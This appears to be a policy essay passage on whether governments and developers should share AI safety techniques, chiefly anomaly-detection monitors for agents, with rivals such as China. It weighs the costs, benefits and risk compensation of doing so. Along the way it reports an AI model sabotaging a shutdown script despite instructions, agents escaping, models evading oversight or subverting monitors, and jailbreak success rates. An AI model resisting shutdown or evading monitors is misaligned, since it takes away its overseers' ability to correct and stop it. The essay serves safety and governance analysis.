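Developers can partly measure p − p′ by staging escapes and counting how many the monitor catches in time. If the monitor stops 60% of them and the rival would run it on 80% of its agents, it removes about 48% of the risk, which would lower a 2% risk to roughly 1%. This assumes that real escapes resemble the staged ones and that the monitor works as well on the rival's agents.

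Estimating p itself is harder, because there is no long record of serious AI accidents from which to calculate a frequency. The evidence on how rivals compare is better. Knight and Singer cite American government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models, and standard jailbreaks drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. A developer in that position could gain a lot from safeguards that others already use. But the figures show how readily one model complies with misuse and don't measure how often misuse ends in disaster.

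An engineer can estimate L for an outage or a clean-up, but nobody can do so with much confidence for a pandemic or a war. This matters because a large enough L makes sharing worthwhile despite almost any competitive disadvantage, as the last row of the table suggests. People who expect catastrophe from AI might therefore seem to have to favour sharing.

That doesn't follow, because an official who fears losing a war to the rival will also put a very high number on c, and because a large L adds no benefit if the technique doesn't work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider human extinction a likely result of the present course, so their L is about as large as it could be. They also judge that developers have no robust means of controlling AI that far outperforms humans, and they favour building the capacity for an international halt to frontier development.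 If they are right about control, p − p′ is close to zero for the most dangerous systems, and there is little worth sharing.

Sheehan offers an informal version of the break-even rule. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Those two percentages don't settle the question, because the benefit also depends on how likely an accident was to begin with. If "25% safer" means cutting the chance of an accident by a quarter, and L is 500, the technique is worth 2.5 to the sharer when p is 2% but only 0.25 when p is 0.2%. Whether the harm from a 2% gain in the rival's capability outweighs that benefit depends on how close the competition is. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model is 25% safer.

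### A permissive action link for AI

Advocates of sharing often refer to the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States helped the Soviet Union to develop PALs. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Matheny was a commissioner of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body that the US Congress set up in 2018. Ding cites the NSCAI's podcast, *National Security Commission on AI*, which lists two conversations with Matheny in 2020 under the title "Marshaling AI Cooperation".

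Matheny took the rivalry with China seriously. In October 2020 he discussed coordinating AI development with NATO and making India the focus of an American strategy to counter China on another podcast, Eye on AI (2020). Someone can want to compete with a state and still want its weapons to have good safeguards.

The commission took up the idea more cautiously in its 2021 final report. The relevant chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommends that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on features that would keep advanced autonomous weapons out of the wrong hands, such as standard ways to stop unauthorised people from using them or reprogramming their key parameters. The United States could then, "if appropriate", share these methods with Russia, China and possibly other countries to prevent the weapons from spreading or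 escaping control.

The commission acted largely out of self-interest. It expected Russia and China to field less rigorously tested systems than the United States, and feared that a malfunction could accidentally escalate a conflict. It still opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because no state could verify that the others were complying. A shared lock largely avoids that problem because a government has its own reasons to stop thieves and mutineers from using its weapons.

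But the commission had no technique to share. In an endnote, NSCAI doubted whether AI has any equivalent of the PAL, meaning a technology that would make unauthorised or accidental escalation less likely "without simultaneously significantly increasing the military performance of that system". It therefore recommended funding research that might produce one, and wanted governments to decide case by case whether to share it. (The endnote dates the American transfer of PAL technology to the 1970s, about a decade later than Bucknall and colleagues do.)

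The commission did not mention anomaly detection either. A lock checks whether the person giving orders is authorised to do so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in their own developer's test, so a lock against outsiders would not have stopped them, but a monitor might have. The chapter comes closest to proposing a monitor with its "automated escalation tripwires", which the United States, Russia and China could agree to build into their systems. In specified scenarios, a tripwire would stop a conflict from escalating automatically. It would have to detect that such a scenario had begun, but because the parties would specify the scenarios in advance, it might look more like a hazard classifier than an anomaly detector.

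### Where later advocates draw the line

Knight and Singer favour sharing tools that sit outside the model, but not details of its inner workings. They think the United States and China could discuss content filters, usage restrictions and execution guardrails, which limit what a system can do as it runs, without revealing how either side builds its models. Both countries need better safeguards, because skilled attackers can get past the current ones, which also block many legitimate requests, such as those from researchers working on defences against biological weapons.

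Knight and Singer would have rivals share how they test models but keep secret the exact methods that make a model misbehave. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, which attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, and how they use language models in place of human experts on those teams. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, including which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones.

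Anomaly detection isn't on their list, but some methods of it would meet their criterion. A detector that compares an agent's tool calls with past logs would probably qualify because it works from outside the model, while one that reads the model's activations would not. Excluding the second kind seems right for a finished detector, since its means and covariances summarise how a particular model processes its inputs. But excluding the general method is too strict, because the formula for Mahalanobis distance reveals nothing about anyone's model.

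Sheehan wants the two countries to share ways of testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control. This is a form of detection, but it measures what a model can do, while anomaly detection monitors what it does in use. He concedes that learning to test for a capability can be close to learning to build it. Where direct technical exchange is too risky, he suggests the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing.

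He also insists that the United States should not loosen its chip controls in return for Chinese work on safety, and should walk away if that is all China wants. He argues that safety work done as a concession would be half-hearted. This fits the argument from self-interest, which relies on the recipient wanting the technique, since a government that runs a monitor only in return for concessions may give its alarms little attention.

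Scientists from rival countries have backed similar ideas in more general terms. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference, was meant to identify areas of mutual interest where competitors could work together. Its priorities include monitoring AI systems after deployment, which includes anomaly detection. A 2024 statement from the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called AI safety a global public good and proposed international funds for research on safety and verification. Both documents support joint research on problems rivals share, but a scientist can sign either one without agreeing that a developer should give its own monitor to a competitor.

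### Publishing safety work

A simpler proposal is to publish safety techniques for everyone. Publication reaches small developers that no diplomatic dialogue would include, and it requires no negotiation with them. The benefits can also add up. If five rivals each face a separate 2% risk and publication cuts each risk to 1%, the gain in the earlier example is 25 instead of 5. The publisher's competitive loss may well grow more slowly than the benefits, because each customer it loses can go to only one of the five rivals.

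However, attackers can also read what is published. If they learn to evade the monitor, so that each rival's risk falls only to 1.5%, the gain drops by half. The publisher's own monitor also becomes easier to evade, and the publisher must include that loss in c.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* claims that safety and performance are separate streams of research, which is the main reason to think that publishing safety techniques need not help rivals compete. In its example, a model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details of how to build a bomb is a safety measure. The proceedings also observe that a model's performance can improve with little change in its safety.

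That observation shows that developers can add capability without adding safety. The case for publishing depends instead on whether they can add safety without adding capability, and training on human feedback often adds both. The refusal example is better evidence for the case, because refusing a request for bomb designs doesn't make a model better at physics.

The workshop's participants proposed measures ranging from crisis hotlines and incident reports to watermarks and joint red teaming, but not anomaly detection. Researchers already publish a great deal about anomaly detection, however, so any rival can read how to compute a Mahalanobis distance, set a threshold for false alarms or check an agent's tool calls against past sequences. The main things a developer can still withhold are its finished software, trained detectors and logs.

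Open research lowers the value of giving a rival a finished monitor, because the sharer should count only the improvement over what the rival could build from published papers. If the rival could cut the risk from 2% to 1.3% by itself, and the finished monitor would cut it to 1%, sharing removes only 0.3 percentage points of risk. With L at 500, that reduction is worth 1.5, so sharing the monitor is worthwhile only if c is below 1.5.

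## The case for sharing only rules, verification methods and incident reports

Some people accept that a rival's accidents can hurt everyone but still would not share a monitor with that rival. They would cooperate only on rules, verification methods and incident reports, because sharing these reveals little technical knowledge and gives away little competitive advantage.

Karson Elmgren argues for this in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary for the American research organisation RAND. Elmgren agrees with the advocates of a PAL for AI that the United States can gain from making a competitor safer, but thinks it is safer to discuss the rules around the models than the models themselves, because many safety techniques, including training on human feedback, can also make AI more capable.

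The two countries could compare their existing frameworks for managing AI risk, one from an American standards institute and one from a Chinese industry alliance. They could discuss if-then commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if its model has a particular ability. They could also define red lines, the levels of capability or kinds of dangerous behaviour that call for greater concern.

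Elmgren expects the United States to learn from China about incident reporting. As of January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. They could ask their Chinese counterparts, for instance, how soon a company has to report an incident and what officials do with the reports.

Elmgren also thinks that talks about rules could make it easier to share techniques later. American experts had dealt with their Soviet counterparts before the United States shared PALs. They had no such history with China or Pakistan, which hindered sharing even though circumstances tended to favour it.

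Sharing rules can still encourage a rival to take more risks. Elmgren compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster, and concedes that some nontechnical topics could have the same effect. Avoiding technical subjects mainly protects the most sensitive details.

### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues more systematically examine the risks of cooperating with a rival. They rate how serious each of their four risks is in four areas of work. They rate progress by the rival separately from progress at the global frontier, because a rival that catches up shrinks the leader's advantage even if the world's best systems get no better.

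Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures, standards and best practices. Infrastructure means the hardware, software and processes outside a model that support safety research. Evaluations are tests of a model's abilities and safety.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
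|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it mostly confirms claims about a system and doesn't improve it | Minimal: the parties can limit checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: work on hardware checks may require details of the hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor to fake compliance, though open development makes this harder |
| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can keep to knowledge they share | Minimal: the parties can leave out national security matters | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems, though some states have bent standards to their own interests |
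| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help capability research, but are not critical to it | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use the tools too, though partners may notice | Moderate: building on existing systems may reveal how they work | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computing power or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: tests may include ways to draw out ability, but dedicated capability research matters far more | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those ways | Moderate: tests for weapons or cyberattack skills draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a rival access to a model, though it would struggle to abuse this unnoticed |

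No rating in the table is worse than moderate, and only protocols are rated minimal throughout. Bucknall and colleagues' preference for verification and protocols follows from these ratings, but they don't tell states to avoid the other two areas.

These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues reason from examples and from ideas about how states compete, but they don't count leaks from past projects or define how large a "moderate" risk is. Another group of experts could reasonably fill in some of the cells differently. Several of the low ratings also assume that the parties will avoid dangerous subjects, and most kinds of cooperation look fairly safe on that assumption.

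The table also leaves out benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to assess. This omission matters most for protocols, because writing down what everybody already knows reveals little but may not teach the rival much either. In the break-even rule, c would be close to zero, and p − p′ might be too.

Incident standards are one kind of protocol that could bring in new information. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and Bucknall and colleagues think data on incidents that never reach the news may be crucial for estimating risk. Before rivals can exchange such data, they need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it has to be, what a report must contain and who may read it.

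The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a group with Chinese and British leaders, suggests some common fields for incident reports: what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. The proposal would also cover near misses and set a boundary between public and confidential information. If an agent escaped, its developer could fill in these fields without explaining how its monitor computes a score.

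### Checking a claim without seeing everything

Verification is the most technical part of this position, and supporters include it because confirming a known claim usually requires less information than investigating a system from scratch. Bucknall and colleagues contrast finding out what data a model was trained on with checking whether it was trained on one particular dataset. An inspector doing the check needs a yes-or-no answer and has less reason to look at anything else.

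Supporters of this approach cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The host knew in advance how much detail a foreign aircraft could record.

Rivals have also developed verification methods together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union developed and tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty on nuclear tests. It argues that such technology favours collaboration because every country benefits when all adopt the same standard. Joint work may also build trust, since each side can examine a method before relying on it.

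A promise to monitor agents may be worth little without verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a developer keeps most of the benefit of a more capable system, while all of humanity shares the danger. Each country may therefore race ahead even if all would prefer restraint. Verification lets countries that distrust each other coordinate, for example by confirming that model evaluation results are authentic.

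However, checking a promise about a monitor could be intrusive. If a developer claims that all its agents run under a monitor, its rival could send inspectors to read the logs and visit the data centres, but the inspectors would also see customers' business and the security systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that the approaches available at the time would require so much transparency that they could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology.

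Its solution is a mechanism added to AI chips that would do the job of a trusted third party. It would confirm that the chips' owner was keeping to an agreement without revealing the details, and could also enforce the rules automatically. The design would be open source so that every party could look for hidden weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues likewise recommend open development, with rewards for people who find flaws, as a defence against backdoors.

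In 2025 most verification methods were still being researched. Bucknall and colleagues describe secure methods for verifying how computing hardware is used as being at an early stage. They consider formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents. A state that wants to share only verification methods will therefore have to develop many of them first, perhaps with the rival. Working together could require its chip engineers to discuss details it would rather keep secret, so this part of the middle position is less cautious than it sounds.

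### How a test can teach a rival to improve its model

Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability tries to bring out the most the model can do. A model may fail a task when a tester simply asks, then succeed with a better prompt, extra training or tools. The search for such improvements is called elicitation.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Testers find it useful, and some developers have built it into their reasoning models' standing instructions. A similar discovery in a dangerous field would be sensitive. If a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with an ordinary prompt and 50% with the testers' best method, the testers learn that the model is more dangerous than it seemed. But a rival that receives the method can use it to improve its own model's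 score.

A test can help a rival even without the elicitation method, because the rival can use its score to check whether each change to a model has strengthened the tested ability. Elmgren warns that a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model in them.

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones. (Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between private citizens, in this case mainly Americans and Chinese.) Evasive capabilities would help a model escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. Guest and Williams would share technical details of tests for evasive capabilities but not offensive ones, because a rival could hardly use a model's ability to evade all human oversight against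 another country. Sheehan's proposal to share tests covers both kinds.

The distinction reduces the danger of sharing tests but doesn't remove it. Guest and Williams note that methods for testing whether a model can replicate on its own may help people build better agents of any kind. Discussing a test can also reveal how capable the sharing party's models are. If a finding only applies to models above a certain level of ability, anyone who reports it probably has such a model.

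Some work on evaluations carries less risk. Bucknall and colleagues point to general software for running tests, such as Inspect from the British AI Safety Institute, and to research on whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. A rival that receives such software can run tests more easily, but it still has to write the sensitive questions itself.

### Where monitors fit

Bucknall and colleagues place monitoring systems under infrastructure, the area with the most moderate ratings. But they are more favourable to jointly evaluating the systems that control and supervise AI. They write that this does not seem to carry the same risks as jointly evaluating the models, such as advancing a rival's capabilities.

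Developers can test monitors together without building one together or giving one away. Two developers could agree on a set of staged escapes, run their own monitors on it and exchange only the results, without revealing their code or baselines. However, Bucknall and colleagues also want monitors tested against cyberattacks, possible biological hazards and models that deliberately subvert them. A realistic test of this kind could contain working attack methods, and a list of the escapes that the monitors missed would help an attacker. Sharing only the overall score is much safer than sharing the individual failures, but the other developer learns less from it.

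Guest and Williams go beyond the middle position by including anomaly detection among three technical subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss at low risk. The other two are keeping AI systems safe when they interact and preventing them from seeking excessive power. They reason that anomaly detection serves mainly as a safeguard, and that its false alarms and delays can make a system less convenient. They argue from the technique's purpose and offer no measurements of what a recipient gains. They also warn that technical details can reveal the capabilities of the monitored system. Discussing the method is therefore safer than explaining how it works on a particular unreleased agent.

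### What rivals can discuss

Guest and Williams assess topics by two dangers. The first is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities. The second is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how advanced a country's systems are against its government's wishes. They find that many topics pose little of either danger, including national regulation, lessons from third-party audits and possible routes to an AI catastrophe. Discussing these topics is safest if participants keep to public information, but Guest and Williams concede that unpublished findings would make some discussions more productive.

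Even a conversation about rules can reveal what a developer's models can do. If a participant mentions that a developer has begun red teaming for a particular danger, the others may infer that its models could now pose that danger. A sudden tightening of safeguards could suggest that the models have become much more capable. It is unclear whether such disclosures make competitors race harder. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which disclosure increases the danger, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

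Competing companies can sort their own practices by what each would reveal. Staff background checks, arrangements for outside audits, and rules that prevent any employee from releasing a model alone reveal almost nothing about how a model works. A developer can publish its procedures for all of these, along with its general approach to risk assessment and red teaming. Alignment techniques, which train a model to do what its makers intend, are much riskier to share because they often improve the product. Model evaluations are risky too, since they may include elicitation methods.

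Cybersecurity and incident reporting are harder to classify. Developers can safely publish general security advice and a common reporting form. But an exact description of a company's defences would help an attacker, and a completed incident report may alert a competitor to a useful ability that it hadn't known models could have. A developer might share such details with an industry body or a single trusted partner, but this would leave out smaller companies that may need the help more.

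Governments have to consider politics as well as leaks. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, reports a poll taken before the two presidents' meeting in September 2026. Seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues rated twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The poll is a rough guide at best, because it was small and Kimmel, a former diplomat, found most respondents through professional connections.

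Its results are still hard to reconcile with cooperating only where little technical knowledge changes hands. Closing security holes is technical work. The topics that scored best on feasibility and value combined included the danger that AI could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Both governments want to prevent terrorists from getting such help, but Bucknall and colleagues worry about exposing specialist knowledge in this field.

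Agreements on rules can also fail because the two sides understand them differently. Kimmel recalls the 2015 agreement that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement proved unenforceable, in part because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A rule based on a measurable result would at least avoid that dispute.

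### Following a rule without the technique

Suppose two rivals agree that each must stop at least 60% of staged escapes while interrupting no more than 1% of harmless sessions. A developer with a good monitor can comply immediately, but signing gives a developer without one only a target to meet.

Figures from the World Internet Conference suggest that the gap between rules and means is common. Its researchers used public information up to August 2026 to check 24 countries for what they call relatively stable arrangements.

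| Arrangement | Countries that have it, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing their activity and detecting anomalies | 6 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risk, limiting permissions and controlling deployment | 5 |

Far more countries can write a standard than have arrangements for detecting anomalies or controlling deployment. This is indirect evidence about rivals, because the researchers assessed countries rather than developers. A company may have an excellent monitor in a country with no public arrangements. The researchers also recommend that countries with the means share evaluation tools and practical experience, which goes further than agreeing on rules.

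Supporters of the middle position can reply that a good rule sets an outcome and lets each side choose how to reach it. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols are especially suitable for governments when they specify outcomes instead of actions. An action-based rule might require every developer to compute a Mahalanobis distance from the activations in a particular layer and halt the agent when the score passes a threshold. That would reveal one developer's method, which might work badly on another's model. Under the 60% rule, one developer could analyse logs, another could use probes, and a third could give its agents fewer permissions so that most escapes fail without any detector.

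This reply is convincing when the rival has good engineers. They can read the published research on anomaly detection, and they have their own agents' logs, which they would need anyway to set a baseline. The reply is much weaker for a small developer that can't afford such staff. An outcome-based rule also depends on keeping the staged escapes secret from developers, who could otherwise tune their monitors to catch those and little else.

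In the earlier case, an accident in the rival's system has a 2% chance of happening and would cost the sharer 500. Suppose the outcome rule alone would lower a struggling rival's risk to 1.8%, while the rule and a shared monitor together would lower it to 1%. The outcome rule is then worth 1 to the sharer, which is enough to justify it if agreeing to it costs almost nothing. Adding the monitor is worth another 4, so by the break-even rule, sharing the outcome rule without the monitor makes sense only if handing it over would cost the sharer more than 4.

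## The case for withholding safety techniques from a rival

People who would withhold a safety technique dispute both sides of the break-even rule. They think giving a hostile state a working monitor greatly harms the giver, because dependable AI makes that state stronger wherever it uses AI. They also doubt that the monitor would reduce the risk of an accident, since the rival may respond by running more agents or giving them more dangerous work.

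### A contest for power

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose almost any AI agreement with China. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research organisation, published their article in July. They argue that AI increases a state's power and that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, so neither can safely let the other get ahead.

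Supporters of withholding safety techniques expect China to sign restrictions and then break them, while American law would hold American companies to the same terms. They also think China favours limits because it is behind in AI models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They argue that verification wouldn't help because the same model can write legal briefs and phishing campaigns, and an inspector would see no change in it.

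Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible. They want strict export controls on "the entire stack", including chips, cloud access, software, intellectual property and the movement of skilled people. As a warning they cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. (By their own account, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that contains this example, after a conversation with one of them about the ideas.)

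They never discuss giving China a safety technique, and only part of their argument applies to doing so. The export controls would cover a monitor, because it is software and teaching Chinese engineers to use it transfers expertise. The nuclear precedent is relevant to techniques that also make a model more capable, such as training on human feedback, but much less relevant to a tool that only stops a misbehaving agent.

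The argument about cheating doesn't apply to an unconditional gift, because a state that accepts a monitor hasn't promised anything in return. Giving the monitor away also doesn't slow American developers.

One of Dodge and Hochberg's examples even supports sharing. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop the most capable models from spreading. But China builds its own models, and if those also resist shutdown, Americans have an interest in China being able to stop them.

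### A lead of months

*Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report (Remler 2026), estimates that Chinese systems have been roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best American ones over the past two years. With such a short lead, even a little help can matter. If a shared monitor let a Chinese developer release an agent two months earlier, it would remove a sixth of a 12-month lead or two-thirds of a 3-month one.

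The stakes are higher still if AI begins to improve itself. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) describes a belief among researchers that the first company to master self-improvement could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. An official who holds that belief will set c, the competitive loss from sharing, very high.

Remler warns that a Chinese system that can carry out a fully automated cyberattack is a threat even if an American system is better at it, so danger should not be judged by the size of the American lead. By that standard, whether sharing a safety technique endangers Americans depends on how it changes the Chinese system. Training a model to refuse strangers' requests for cyberattacks makes it less dangerous, but a monitor that keeps a military hacking agent on its assigned target makes the agent more dependable, and so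 more dangerous.

His recommendations are about learning what Chinese models can do and warning others. The American government would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release, test Chinese models in secret at national laboratories, and issue alerts about their security flaws. It would also set testing guidelines for companies that host the models and report on China's AI industry twice a year. American developers would share information about threats through a common centre, and officials would meet monthly with allies such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

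Remler's plan doesn't involve giving China a safety technique. He presents it as a complement to tighter export controls and other measures to weaken China's AI industry. But Chinese developers could read the published assessments and fix the flaws, which might make some of their models safer.

Remler also objects that "safety" means something different in China, where the rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that subverts state power. This objection applies to some safety tools more than others. A hazard classifier learns to flag whatever its owner labels as hazardous, so software that blocks questions about nerve gas could also block questions about a protest. A monitor that compares an agent's tool calls with past logs is less useful to a censor.

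### Suspicion on both sides

Even a government that wanted to share might find it politically impossible. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that top American officials doubted whether any AI agreement could be enforced or verified. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected AI guardrails. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the summit produced a further "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November.

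Chinese officials are also suspicious. When an AI researcher's warning set off an American debate about safety in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The spokesperson treated American alarm as part of the rivalry, but did not claim that safety talks are a trick to hold China back. Trump has accused China of encouraging opposition to data centres in the United States.

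Remler reports that in 2023 Chinese military commentators argued that Western AI systems could subtly influence their users because the training data reflects Western political values. An official with that worry would be reluctant to run an American detector on Chinese AI agents. But Chinese leaders also have reasons to want techniques for controlling AI. In September China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

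### When safety encourages risk

A safety measure that makes each act less dangerous can lead people to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case for this effect, called risk compensation, in a 1975 study of federal safety standards for American cars. He concluded that the required equipment protected occupants but led drivers to drive less carefully. He estimated that the two effects almost cancelled out, with fewer deaths among occupants and more among pedestrians. A state that gives its rival a monitor is in a similar position to the pedestrian, because it may suffer from the rival's recklessness but cannot control it.

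Nuclear weapons present a similar problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, notes that Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even though he knew that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish. The political scientist Peter Feaver worried that coded locks would encourage riskier nuclear postures. A leader who trusts the locks might, for example, send weapons to more bases or keep more of them ready to fire.

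Karson Elmgren raises the same concern by comparing AI safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes. A company that uses its agents to repair web pages might let them handle bank transfers once it has a good monitor.

To include this effect in the break-even rule, let r be the chance that a single deployment causes a serious accident, and n the number of deployments. When the risks are small, the total is approximately

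p = n × r

Suppose the detector halves the risk per deployment, r, and the rival then triples its number of deployments, n. The total risk rises from nr to 3n × r/2, which is 1.5 times as high. If deployments only double, the total risk stays the same.

If a detector removes a share d of the risk per deployment, total risk falls only if deployments grow by a factor of less than 1/(1 − d). With a detector that removes 20% of the risk, total risk rises once deployments grow by more than 25%. With one that removes 90%, deployments would have to grow more than tenfold.

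In the earlier example, with a 2% risk, a loss of 500 and a monitor that halves the risk, the benefit now depends on how the rival responds:

| Rival's deployments after sharing | New total risk | Benefit to the sharer, before subtracting c |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% | 5 |
| Half as many again | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| Twice as many | 2% | 0 |
| Three times as many | 3% | −5 |

In the last row, sharing is a mistake even if c is zero. And c probably isn't zero, because a rival that triples its deployments will also earn more or gain military strength. The calculation assumes that every deployment is equally dangerous. If the rival moves its agents to riskier work, the total can rise even if the number of agents doesn't.

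### Two formal models

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask how a safety breakthrough could reach every AI company and still leave their systems as risky as before. In their model, each level of performance has a maximum level of safety, which falls as performance rises. A breakthrough raises that maximum at every level of performance. A company can then keep its performance unchanged and gain the extra safety, but competition pushes it to use some or all of the gain to build a more powerful system instead.

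A much simpler example with a single company shows how the entire safety gain can disappear. Let P be performance, and let the chance of disaster be k × P, where a smaller k means better safety technology. The company earns P if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one, so its expected profit is

P × (1 − kP)

This is highest when P = 1/(2k), which makes the chance of disaster 50% whatever the value of k. If research halves k, the company doubles its performance and the risk is the same as before. (The 50% is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Now suppose that no company can build a system with a performance above 8:

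| k | Performance the company chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.08 | 6.25 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.025 | 8 | 20% |

The first safety improvement doesn't reduce the risk, because the company turns it into performance. Once the company reaches its technical limit, it can no longer do this, so further improvements reduce the risk.

The full model behaves similarly. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains that small safety improvements may have no effect until companies reach a level where more performance is prohibitively expensive. Past that level, further safety improvements always reduce risk. Oddly, safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at their limit. The model assumes that safety research won't raise that limit.

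An improvement can even increase total risk in this model, but only if it applies at all levels of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

Stafford and colleagues use a somewhat different model and find that safety research can increase risk. Two states race to develop a technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge, which can rise over time. In every period a state may wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Only a state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

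If a disaster happens, both states get −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e measures the enmity between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The model therefore assumes that a disaster is worse than losing. Safety research reduces the chance of a disaster each time a state deploys the most capable version.

In one example with fairly low enmity (e = 0.3), both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, they can settle on a safer course in which neither deploys while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. Research that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% makes a disaster more likely overall, because it removes the states' reason for restraint.

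The more hostile two states are, the more danger they tolerate before they hold back. They are then more likely to be using the most capable version already, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. This makes the two arguments for withholding hard to combine. If China and the United States are as hostile as Dodge and Hochberg believe, risk compensation is a weaker reason to withhold, though helping China would put the United States at a greater military disadvantage.

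In the model, keeping a rival behind can also be dangerous. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a reasonable chance of winning, it may gamble on a system it barely understands. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely. But a trailing state that is moderately hostile or has little chance of winning tends to wait, and the shared risk rises when it catches up.

Neither model estimates how today's developers would respond to a free monitor. Stafford and colleagues also assume that, where several outcomes are possible, the states settle on the one with the lowest risk, though real rivals may not. They suggest only that researchers sometimes wait to share a technique until it substantially reduces the danger, or work on the safety of less powerful systems that states might use instead.

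### Would the rival hold back without it?

Risk compensation can occur only if the rival was holding back out of caution. Remler's account suggests that many Chinese companies weren't. In March 2026, millions of people in China connected an agent framework called OpenClaw to Chinese models, and every major Chinese technology company launched its own version within days. At the time, agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. If weak safeguards barely slowed these companies, better ones would probably not speed them up much, and the reduction in risk per agent would be mostly a gain.

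Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they feared horrific mistakes. A technique that made such weapons somewhat safer could persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remained. Sharing locks for advanced autonomous weapons, an idea from the American commission, is therefore more likely to lead to risk compensation than sharing a monitor for office agents.

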